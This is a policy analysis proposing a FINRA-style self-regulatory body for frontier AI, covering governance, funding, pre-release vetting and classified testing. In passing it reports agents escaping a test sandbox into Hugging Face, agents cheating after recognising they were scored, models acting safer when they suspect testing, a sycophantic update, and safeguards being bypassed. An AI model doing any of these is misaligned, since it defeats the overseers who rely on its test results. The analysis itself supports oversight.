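In the early 1990s the NASD ran the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers, called market makers, who traded on it. Market makers offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, or spread. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. The SEC reported in August 1996 that market makers had quoted many shares only in even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½. That kept the spread at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250 instead of $125.

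Dealers who offered better prices sometimes faced harassment or refusals to trade with them. The convention held even though the Justice Department found no evidence that all the market makers had expressly agreed on it.

The NASD had evidence of the convention by 1990 and failed to investigate it properly. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (1996) lists other failures. The NASD did too little to make market makers trade at the prices they had posted or report their trades on time. It also judged some membership applicants by criteria that were not in its rules and took unreasonably long to process their applications. The SEC blamed the "undue influence" of market makers for part of this. A captured AI body could likewise overlook misconduct by its leading members and make it hard for new firms to join.

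The NASD settled the case, and the SEC censured it. The SEC sought no fine because the NASD had committed to spend $100 million on surveillance and staff. The NASD also accepted 14 undertakings, one of which required people from outside the industry to fill at least half the seats on its board and on several important committees. Another gave the staff sole discretion, under the board's general supervision, over what to investigate, whom to prosecute and which firms to admit. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary cases, and internal auditors would report to a committee with a non-industry majority.

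The NASD appointed a committee to review its governance in November 1994, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (1997), and by the time of the settlement most of its governors came from outside the industry. The SEC therefore demanded less than the NASD had already done, since it required only half the seats to go to outsiders. The undertaking on staff looks more valuable for an AI body, because a director from Google can do only limited damage if directors have no say in which models the testers examine.

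A rule about outside directors also needs a good definition of an outsider. The NASD for a time counted outside directors of brokerage firms as public members, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged to the industry. An AI statute would have to specify whether a professor who owns shares in Anthropic or the head of a charity that OpenAI funds counts as independent.

### FINRA's request for an industry majority

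FINRA's board now has seats for 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026): three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Small firms make up 89% of the membership but elect the same number of governors as large firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes (FINRA, 2026). Despite its public majority, the board re-elected Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage firm Raymond James, as its chair in July, according to Randall's *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg* (2026).

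On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry, rather than the public, hold the majority in its governance, according to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), an article on the small news site Bureaucracy Times.

| | Present board | Proposed board |
|---|---|---|
| Members, including the chief executive | 22 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Majority | Public, by 12 to 10 | Industry, by one or two seats |
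| Public share of the public and industry seats | 55% | 42% to 47% |
| Longest consecutive service | Six years | Nine years |

FINRA argues that a smaller board would be more efficient and could include firms of different sizes and types and make better use of the industry's expertise. It also says the reasons for the old safeguards have weakened. The NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so FINRA no longer owns a market whose dealers it polices. Professional staff control enforcement decisions, the SEC supervises FINRA, and the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA adds that its adjudication is independent of its members, but this is overstated, because two of the three people on its hearing panels come from the industry.

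Selling Nasdaq removed a serious conflict of interest. But market makers could have discouraged the NASD from enforcing rules against them even if it had not owned a stock market, and large brokerage firms could do the same today. Most worrying, the industry could also hold a majority on the nominating committee, which would give it the largest say in choosing the public governors who are supposed to keep it in check.

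Every version of the proposed board would give public members less than half the seats, so FINRA has separately asked the SEC to release it from the 1996 undertaking. FINRA can make both requests because the Exchange Act guarantees investors and issuers only one seat between them. The public majority depends on FINRA's by-laws, which FINRA can change with the SEC's approval. If an AI body is meant to keep an independent majority, its statute should require one, so that only Congress can remove the requirement.

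### Whether FINRA favours the firms that fund it

Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised FINRA for serving the brokerage firms that fund it more than the investors it is meant to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

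FINRA can label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year it had this power. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and links to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG is not a neutral observer, because it advises law firms that handle securities disputes, but anyone can check the records it used.

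Bennett's criticism is the most credible because he knows how firms respond to fines. It fits FINRA's largest fine of 2025, against Robinhood Securities, which was less than 1% of the parent group's yearly revenue. FINRA has since appointed to its board a former SEC commissioner who works for Robinhood. The appointment shows how closely FINRA and its larger members are connected, though it is not improper on a board with industry seats.

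FINRA's general answer to the charge of favouritism, which it gave in November, is that its staff decide enforcement cases, not member firms. It also keeps fines out of its operating budget, and its board separately approves how to spend them, as it did in March. This removes the temptation to fine firms to raise money, but not the temptation to go easy on firms that pay large fees.

FINRA's recent reforms have not settled the argument. Outside reviewers examined its enforcement programme in 2026, and experts told Law360 that the recommendations could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperation (*FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*). FINRA also asked for ideas on making its arbitration of customer disputes faster and cheaper. Michael Bixby, president of PIABA, the association of investors' lawyers, called the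 possible changes "the industry's wish list" (Waddell 2026, *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules*). Another lawyer, Brian Rubin, thought they addressed problems that one or both sides had complained about for years.

The evidence suggests that FINRA does not deter its largest members very well. The evidence does not show that self-regulation is the reason, because none of these critics compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same work, and large companies also treat government fines as a business expense. The weakness would still matter more in AI, where nearly all the first members would be very large companies.

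### Capture with a handful of members

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might begin with five. Five companies would find it much easier to recognize and act on shared interests. Capture can also happen with a large membership. The NASD's many market makers influenced their regulator for years, even without an express agreement among all of them.

Thomas expects rivalry among developers to help, because each rule burdens them differently and at least one of them will usually want the body to enforce it against the others. That seems right for a rule that burdens OpenAI much more than Google. The argument fails for rules that burden all of them, such as a longer review or a harder biology test, which are the rules the public would most need the body to defend. Ownership ties also weaken the rivalry. Google owns part of Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Thomas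 warns of voting blocs based on such holdings.

Leniency would also be harder to detect in an AI regulator than in FINRA. When FINRA overlooks a bad broker, customers lose money, complain and sue. A hacking test that is too easy produces no victims until somebody misuses a model that passed it, which may take years or never happen. An AI regulator could therefore keep a perfect record through luck. This makes Graham Steele's case for public oversight stronger for AI than for brokerage.

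AI companies could also influence the body through its staff. The people best able to test a frontier model have usually worked for one of the companies that build them, and many will want to work for one again. Refusing to hire them would not solve the problem. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The replacement resigned after about three months, which left the office with an acting head.

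Thomas proposes full-time staff who answer to the board, so that they become loyal to the body. Developers would also lend it employees for the technical committees that draft rules, which would keep its knowledge current. These employees would know they were returning to their companies, so they should not draft the pass mark for a test those companies are about to take.

He would also have each developer name safety officers, who would form a standing committee that reports directly to the board. The electricity grid's SRO has a similar committee of industry experts. Safety officers who sign off on important tests might need a licence from the SRO, much as actuaries and lawyers need credentials. An employee who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse when a manager wants to hide a bad result, and the licence would still be valuable at another company.

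The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would make testing a career, with scholarships in return for service and rules on conflicts of interest. One such rule would bar staff from joining a developer for a year after leaving the SRO. They would probably have to be paid for that year, or few good engineers would accept the job.

### Designs for the board

Google's FARO would have a board of independent and industry representatives. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that a mixed board is not enough and asks for a public-interest majority. He also points out that Google wants the body to balance safety against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". That mandate may matter as much as how the seats are divided, because independent directors with a legal duty to consider speed could approve a weak test in good conscience.

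Hassabis wants the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source AI community. Technical experts could tell when staff had been misled by a test result. Open-source developers would have a commercial reason to resist rules written to suit Google and OpenAI. But companies such as Nvidia also release open-weight models, so a large company could take the open-source seat unless eligibility is carefully defined. A distinguished AI researcher may also depend on the large developers for funding or access to models.

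Thomas thinks good judgment, political skill and a willingness to confront people matter more in a director than scientific fame. Directors would approve rules and hear appeals, while the staff would design and run the tests. He would give independent directors two or three more seats than the industry. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent director, who would need the support of a majority of both the industry directors and the sitting independent directors. Congress would name the first group or leave the choice to a committee from industry, government and civil society.

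Requiring both independent and industry directors to approve new directors should produce a board the companies respect, but it also gives the companies a veto. Suppose the board has seven independent and five industry directors. Three industry directors could block every candidate. If three independent directors left and were not replaced because of this veto, industry directors would hold a five-to-four majority.

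FINRA avoids such gaps by letting governors stay until a successor is ready. The same rule here would preserve the majority, but the companies could keep an accommodating director by rejecting every replacement. A deadline would be better. If the two groups could not agree within, say, 90 days, the supervising agency would choose from the nominating committee's list. Congress would have to keep this a rare exception, since an agency that routinely appointed most of the directors could turn the body into part of the government.

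Thomas also wants the member companies to elect the industry directors, because a board with a seat for every company would grow too large and each director would speak for one firm. He accepts that the founders may each need a seat at first. In an election with 15 members and five industry seats, eight companies voting together could fill all five if every company voted on every seat. Limiting each company to one vote would give smaller developers a fair chance, because any three that backed the same candidate would be sure of a seat.

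The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Allied governments might then trust the body's results more, though their representatives could not see classified tests without clearance. Its authors doubt that a good mix of directors is enough. They warn of "composition drift", in which public directors' outside interests change over the years and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. Their main remedy is to change who pays for what.

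### Fees, a computing charge or neutral money

Google and Hassabis propose that the industry fund the body, as FINRA's members fund FINRA. Member fees would spare it from arguing for its budget in Congress every year. The danger is that a body with five paying members would depend too heavily on each one's fees to risk offending any of them. Gondwe proposes to reduce this danger by making the payments mandatory by law and having an independent administrator handle them.

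The Council on Foreign Relations paper compares industry funding to the way companies pay for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A good rating made a security easier to sell. A bank that expected a poor rating could take its business to another agency, so every agency had a reason to be generous. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

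The comparison fits some AI proposals better than others. Developers could shop around, as the banks did, for an auditor under the White House accord or a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, but they could not do so under a single compulsory SRO. The SRO's weakness would be that its members could together underfund it or threaten to. Having the supervising agency approve the budget would reduce that risk, but it would not address the problem of auditors competing for clients.

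One proposal would split the work into three parts and fund each differently. Only neutral sources outside the industry would fund the writing of standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the testing. The proposal suggests pairing RAND, a research institute with experience in classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

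They would also tie each developer's funding to testers' access through multi-year agreements that cover unreleased models, so that a company could not keep paying its fees while quietly refusing to let testers see its best model. This would be especially useful while participation was voluntary, as it would be at first under Hassabis's plan.

Neutral funding for a regulator is hard to find. Congress provides little and can change the amount every year, and some of the richest donors to AI safety research have also invested in AI developers. Payments that companies must make by law, at a rate they cannot influence, are arguably neutral enough, because a company that has to pay has less power over the regulator than a donor who can stop giving.

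Thomas's plan comes close to such a tax. Companies that provide computing power would pay a charge and pass the cost on to their customers, including those who run foreign or open-weight models on American hardware. The statute would set a minimum and maximum rate as a share of spending on computing, and the supervising agency would approve the budget. No single developer could then threaten to cut off the money.

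But some of the largest providers of computing power also build frontier models, as Google and Microsoft do, or invest in developers, as Amazon has in Anthropic, which it partly owns. These companies would hand over much of the money, even if their customers bore the cost. The charge would also have to cover the computing power that companies supply to themselves. Otherwise a university that rented a few chips would pay, while a developer could train a frontier model in its own data centres without contributing anything.

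Even so, a computing charge seems better than membership fees because it grows with the industry and depends less on how many developers join. The supervising agency should set the rate each year within statutory limits. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for telephone subsidies in *Consumers' Research*.

### An illustrative budget

The figures in this table are assumptions chosen to show how the costs add up, except for the $1 million a year for an engineer, which comes from Thomas.

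| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and scientists | 100 people at $1 million each | $100 million |
| Other staff | 100 lawyers, examiners, security and office staff at $300,000 each | $30 million |
| Computing | 2,000 advanced chips, rented all year at $3 an hour each | $53 million |
| Everything else | Secure offices, outside laboratories, insurance | $40 million |
| Total | | $223 million |

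This total is less than a fifth of FINRA's operating budget. Computing is the most uncertain item. Testing a model that works on a task for days takes far more computing than asking a chatbot a list of questions, and developers might have to lend the body their machines. With 10,000 chips instead of 2,000, computing would cost $263 million and the total would nearly double.

The next table divides the $223 million among the members in two ways. For fees based on revenue, it assumes that five large developers earn 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of their combined revenue. When 45 smaller companies join, the original five still earn 90% of the total in the same proportions, and the newcomers earn equal shares of the rest.

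| Fee | Five members | Fifty members |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $44.6 million each | $4.5 million each |
| By revenue: largest member | $89 million | $80 million |
| By revenue: smallest member | $11 million | $0.5 million |

If five members paid equal shares, one member's refusal to pay would cut the budget by a fifth, equivalent to the salaries of about 44 engineers. With fifty members, the loss would be equivalent to about four salaries. FINRA's 2026 budget averages about $383,000 per firm, though large firms pay much more than small ones.

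Northgate, the invented laboratory with $8 billion in revenue, could afford equal fees, which would take about half of one per cent of its revenue if the body had five members. But Pipit, the start-up with the dangerous biology model, earns $3 million a year and could not pay $4.5 million. Fees would therefore have to rise with company size, so adding members would do little to reduce the body's dependence on its biggest ones. The largest company would pay 40% of the budget with five members and still pay 36% with fifty.

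Fifty members would also build more models, so the body would need more testers. If its costs doubled, the largest member would pay $161 million a year. That member would pay more even though its share would be slightly smaller, so it would have good reason to complain about the budget.

A computing charge would avoid most of this. If American providers supplied $100 billion of computing a year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, a charge of about 22 cents on every $100 would raise the whole $223 million. The body should also hold a reserve of perhaps a year's spending, so it could keep testing while a company challenged the charge in court.

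Public money could still pay for the standards, as the Council on Foreign Relations proposal recommends. If 20 of the 100 engineers wrote standards and the rest ran tests, the standards writers' pay would total $20 million a year, a small price for ensuring that the companies don't fund the people who decide what counts as safe.

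## How a model would be vetted before release

Demis Hassabis wants vetting to start with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Google would start with procedural audits, which check whether a company followed its own published safety process. Neither check can replace the other, because how careful a company is doesn't determine how dangerous its model is.

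### Hassabis's capability tests

Hassabis proposes that developers share each frontier model with the new standards body up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help the body test the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. The tests would also cover agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own. Testers would look for attempts to get around safeguards and for signs of deception. They would also check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and having the model reason in text that people can read.

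The body would initially renew its tests about once a quarter, and it would retire any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the first tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret. It would also work with developers on serious flaws found after release.

Passing the tests would become compulsory once they proved "effective and robust". Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests met that standard, and developers that opposed a compulsory pass could keep finding faults in them for years. A statute could require the supervising agency to decide by a fixed date.

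He also leaves open what counts as a pass. Great skill at hacking need not disqualify a model, because a bank can use that skill to find flaws in its own software. A sensible decision would depend on what the model can do, how hard its safeguards are to defeat, and who will be allowed to use it.

### Google's audits and attestations

Google proposes that every frontier developer publish a safety framework. The framework would define levels of risk and the precautions for each, explain how the company protects unreleased models from theft and tampering, and include a plan for serious incidents. Once a year, a professional audit firm would check whether the company had kept to its framework. Before releasing a "materially new" frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.

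Google adds some protections for the companies. Auditors would work from a standard, limited set of documents, such as model cards, in which developers describe a model and its test results. A company could fix problems or present a plan to fix them before the auditor finalised the report. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence.

Together, these protections could hide a lot. A company could ignore its framework for eleven months, fix the problems during the audit and receive a clean report. The final version should therefore list every problem the auditor found, including those the company had fixed. The limit on documents is worse, because an auditor would need internal logs, rather than a model card, to find a decision like the one OpenAI's staff made in June to let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert.

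Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, Google would move on to substantive audits, in which independent auditors examine the models themselves. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026) that there was no consensus yet on what the standard should be. He also said the FARO would complement classified testing by government agencies and the national laboratories, not replace it.

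| | Hassabis | Google at first | Google later |
|---|---|---|---|
| What examiners study | The model | Documents about the company's process | The model |
| When | Up to 30 days before each release | Every year, with an attestation before each materially new model | Not stated |
| Who examines | The standards body, agencies and national laboratories | Audit firms under contract to the developer | Independent auditors |
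| What follows a bad result | At first, nothing compulsory; later, no US deployment | The company corrects the problem or plans to | Not stated |

The lack of consensus that Walker correctly identifies is a poor reason to delay testing. Government testers already run hacking tests without an agreed standard, and a standard written without much testing experience would probably be bad. A regulator could start annual audits and model tests in the same year and use the early results to set the pass marks.

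### An illustrative 30-day calendar

Neither plan contains a day-by-day schedule, so the one below is an illustration. It follows an invented laboratory, Northgate, through a compulsory review in which the private body tests the model and a federal official decides whether it can be released. If the law also required vetting before internal use, the same steps could come earlier.

| Days | Step | Who acts | Access needed | What can go wrong |
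|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Notice | Northgate books a review; the body reserves staff and chips | A description of the model and Northgate's own test results | Several developers want the same month |
| 1–2 | Secure access | Northgate's engineers and the body's security staff | The version for sale and one without safeguards | The connection fails, or Northgate submits a weaker version |
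| 3–14 | Hacking tests | The body, with government testers for classified parts | The version without safeguards, with tools and a sealed practice network | The model escapes onto real systems |
| 3–14 | Biological tests | Biologists with clearances | Both versions | Written answers are a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory |
| 3–14 | Tests for deception | The body's agent specialists | Full records of the model's actions and reasoning | The model recognises the test and behaves well |
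| 15–16 | Findings | The body tells Northgate in confidence | Northgate sees results, but not secret questions | News of a failure leaks |
| 17–22 | Fixes | Northgate | None for the body | Northgate fixes the examples and not the underlying problem |
| 23–26 | Retest | Testers who did not advise on the fix | The repaired version | A second try succeeds by luck |
| 27–30 | Decision | A federal official | The body's report and Northgate's reply | The official lacks the staff to question either |
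| After release | Monitoring | Northgate reports; the body repeats some tests | Incident reports and the version on sale | An update makes the tested version obsolete |

The 30 days should start when the testers have working access. If they started with Northgate's first email, the company could use up a week of them with technical problems. Northgate should also supply a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the body can later check whether Northgate is selling the model it submitted.

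Testers need the model both with and without its safeguards. The version without them shows what a criminal could do after defeating them, and the version for sale shows how hard the safeguards would be to defeat. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards for government testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

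For the hacking tests, the body might build a copy of a hospital's network and measure how far the model gets. It should first have someone outside the testing team try to break out of the copy, to check that it is isolated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of test. Anthropic had confirmed three similar incidents by early August and later disclosed a fourth.

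Biological risk is hard to measure within the 30 days. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions in a day, but the main concern is uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could do without it. Measuring uplift properly requires a trial in which some novices get the model, others get only the internet, and researchers watch both groups work in a laboratory with harmless materials. The research group Active Site ran such a trial with 153 people in 2025. It took eight weeks, and access to the models of the time did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the main tasks. The body would have to start such a trial well before the 30 days begin, probably with an earlier version of the model, or settle for written questions.

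Developers usually respond to a dangerous ability by adding a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about altering viruses, without removing the ability itself. This may be good enough for a model that stays on Northgate's computers, but it is much less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the safeguard. The retest must use new questions, or Northgate could pass by blocking the old ones.

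The calendar has no tests for effects on jobs, privacy or inequality. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. That may be true, but a review that could block a model because of its effect on employment would be hard to finish in 30 days and even harder to defend in court. Other public bodies could study those effects without delaying a release.

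### Measurement error at the danger line

Suppose the body considers a model dangerous if it can complete more than half of a certain class of hacking tasks. Northgate's model completes 92 of 200, or 46%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, so this result doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold.

The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 46% on 200 tasks, it gives 1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/200), or about 7 percentage points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 53%, so the test does not show whether the model is above the threshold.

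| Tasks | Score | 95% interval | Is the model clearly below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent tasks | 46% | 39% to 53% | No |
| 800 independent tasks | 46% | 43% to 49% | Yes |
| 200 tasks in 40 related groups of five | 46% | 34% to 58% | No |

Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the margin. In the last row, the tasks are not all independent. If five tasks use the same practice network, a model that cannot get into the network will probably fail all five. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 within each group of five, the 200 tasks provide only about as much information as 67 independent ones.

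The rules must state whether the developer or the government has the burden of proof. If Northgate has to show that its model is below the line, the top of the confidence interval must be under 50%. The model would then need to score 43% or less on 200 independent tasks, or 46.5% or less on 800. If the government has to show that the model is above the line, the model could score 56% on 200 tasks and still pass. For a dangerous ability, putting the burden on the developer seems better, partly because it gives developers a reason to want larger tests.

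Retests also give a developer more chances to pass by luck. If any score below 50% passes, a model with a true success rate of 52% should fail, but on a test of 200 tasks it has about a 26% chance of passing. If Northgate can try three times with fresh tasks and no important changes to the model, the chance of passing at least once is about 60%. The body should therefore combine earlier results with later ones unless the developer can show that it really changed the model.

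A 50% line may also be far too high, because attackers can usually try again. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts. The body would have to decide how many attempts a realistic attacker could make.

Tests before release can reveal frequent deception, but they cannot show that a model almost never deceives people. If testers see no deception in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For a model that handles ten million tasks a day, that would mean up to 100,000 deceptions daily.

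Larger tests are expensive mainly because people have to write the tasks. If a good hacking task takes an expert a week to build and check, 800 tasks take about 16 years of work. Replacing them all every quarter, as a strict reading of Hassabis's schedule might require, would occupy about 62 of the 100 engineers and scientists in the illustrative budget full time. AI can draft tasks, but people would still have to check that they measured the right thing. Replacing 200 tasks each quarter, with about 16 experts, looks more realistic.

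### Saturated tests, suspicious models and later updates

A test is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, given 30 attempts at each task, had solved nearly all the tasks it was tested on from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems from 2024. A perfect score has a small statistical error, but testers can't tell from it how much further the model's abilities go. If a law set a threshold as a score on a named test, the threshold would be out of date within a year or two.

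New tests help for a while. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models, released DualChem, the first result of its partnership with CAISI. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly; the best scored roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 questions, the margin of error on the best score is about 4 points.

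The models' judgment was more worrying than their skill at chemistry, and a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the problem. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially harmful. Researchers had expected the models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

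Scale keeps DualChem's questions secret because models learn widely distributed tests. This works only if no developer can see the questions, and Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Before using DualChem to decide whether Google could release a model, a regulator would want proof that nobody at Meta had access to the questions.

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the questions are secret. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Recognising a test can also distort measures of ability, as in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents recognised that they were being scored and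 used this to cheat.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real work. They can also compare a model's conduct in tests with its conduct after release, if the developer keeps suitable records and protects its customers' privacy. Neither method fully solves the problem of a model that has learned to be careful whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. An official should give a clean result on deception less weight than a clean result on hacking, because a model that can hack has to hide that ability to pass, and testers can sometimes bring it out with further training.

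Even a sound result applies only to the version tested. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days, although its own tests before release had mostly looked good. Developers update models often, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements.

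Google's phrase "materially new" could miss important updates, because even a small one can remove an important safeguard. Fully reviewing every update would be impractical. The regulator could instead require a short retest when a developer trains the model further in a dangerous subject, weakens a safeguard, or gives the model new tools or a wider group of users. For routine changes, it could follow the Food and Drug Administration, which can approve a medical device together with a plan for future changes to its software. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval each time. Northgate could similarly agree in advance with the regulator on the updates it expected to make and the tests it would run on each.

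### What CAISI and Britain's institute can test

CAISI can already do much of what the calendar requires, though probably not for every developer at once. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. According to NIST, experts from other agencies can join an evaluation or comment on it through the TRAINS Taskforce. Developers can still decline to take part. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, companies grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

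The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In August, Congress began asking why the center's reports on models had stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees or the industry could influence the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

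It needs the money. DualChem, the first published test from its partnership with Scale, came out 20 months after the partnership was announced. Nobody has said how much of that time was spent on the test, but the pace is much slower than quarterly renewal would require. Scale says it could produce similar tests in any field the government chose, which is encouraging, though Scale has a commercial interest in saying so.

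Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to ABC News. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models for hacking, chemistry, biology and signs that they might escape human control. It had also defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, although this was getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general method of getting past the safeguards on biological questions rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours. A few days of testing can therefore reveal a weak safeguard, but they are less able to show that a strong one will hold against attackers who have months.

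The British institute also depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. It would still be a good partner for an American body, which could send it part of the work when several developers wanted reviews in the same month. The two governments would first need rules for sharing classified results.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The administration has its own framework for testing models but had still not published it on 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework, ordered in June, was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms went to Washington the next day to see it, according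 to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini called the document a draft and found it unclear whether officials had finished it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability, so the framework apparently leaves out biological weapons, as the June order did. The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

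The National Security Agency helps lead the testing. Its deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public therefore does not know which models the government has tested under the framework, what score causes concern, or what officials do about a bad result.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The hacking tests should stay secret, but the administration could publish the steps of the review, the deadlines, the kinds of ability it tests and the ways a developer can challenge a result without revealing the tests.

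The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA's director both has authority over the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and cleared staff and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

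This would be a clear improvement, and the government could do it without waiting for an SRO. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres. A centre that relied on the department for most of its work might hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's test was wrong. A statute could instead have Commerce choose the reviewers and let them report disagreements to the congressional intelligence committees.

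### Classified findings and espionage

An AI body would hold instructions for defeating safeguards and lists of previously unknown software flaws, and it would have access to the strongest unreleased models of several companies. A foreign government would have much more use for these than for the confidential information FINRA's examiners handle, such as a brokerage firm's compliance failures. The Council on Foreign Relations paper, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that the body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

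Models are safest if the body does not collect them. Northgate could keep the weights on its own computers and let testers work there or through a secure connection. Senator Warner's bill would instead send a copy to the NSA. The NSA is better than most organisations at keeping secrets, but each extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. The body could reserve the right to demand a copy for tests it could not run any other way.

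Testing on Northgate's computers creates a different risk, because the company might see the secret questions and train its next model on them. The two sides would need a sealed part of the data centre where Northgate supplied the machines but could not read the questions or answers, and outside engineers should check that it could not. The body should also divide its records so that no employee could see the results for every developer, which would limit what a spy could steal or a tester could take to a competitor.

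Security clearances would cause problems for both the regulator and the developer. Google suggests that the FARO's staff could hold them, but Northgate's engineers would also need them if the government classified a finding about their model. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens and could not normally get a clearance, so the people best able to fix a flaw might be barred from learning what it was. The FARO should write each finding in two parts. The unclassified part should describe the flaw in enough detail for the developer to work from, and the classified part should be reserved for information such as intelligence about who might exploit it.

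The same division would help if Northgate challenged a decision. A company cannot rebut evidence it is not allowed to see. Judges have long experience with classified evidence in criminal cases, where lawyers with clearances can examine it or the government can provide a summary. An AI statute should give developers at least this access.

Tests of a model's hacking ability will also find real flaws in software that hospitals and banks use. The body would want to tell the software's makers at once, but the NSA might prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it against a foreign government. Federal agencies already have a joint process for settling such disputes, and a private body that shared its results with the NSA could be drawn into it. Congress should set a short deadline for telling the makers and let only a senior official outside the NSA extend it.

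The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that too little secrecy could give criminals access to dangerous methods, and that too close a tie to the intelligence agencies could turn the body into one of their branches. It also warns that excessive caution could leave dangerous abilities unexamined, and the United States might then learn of them from an adversary.

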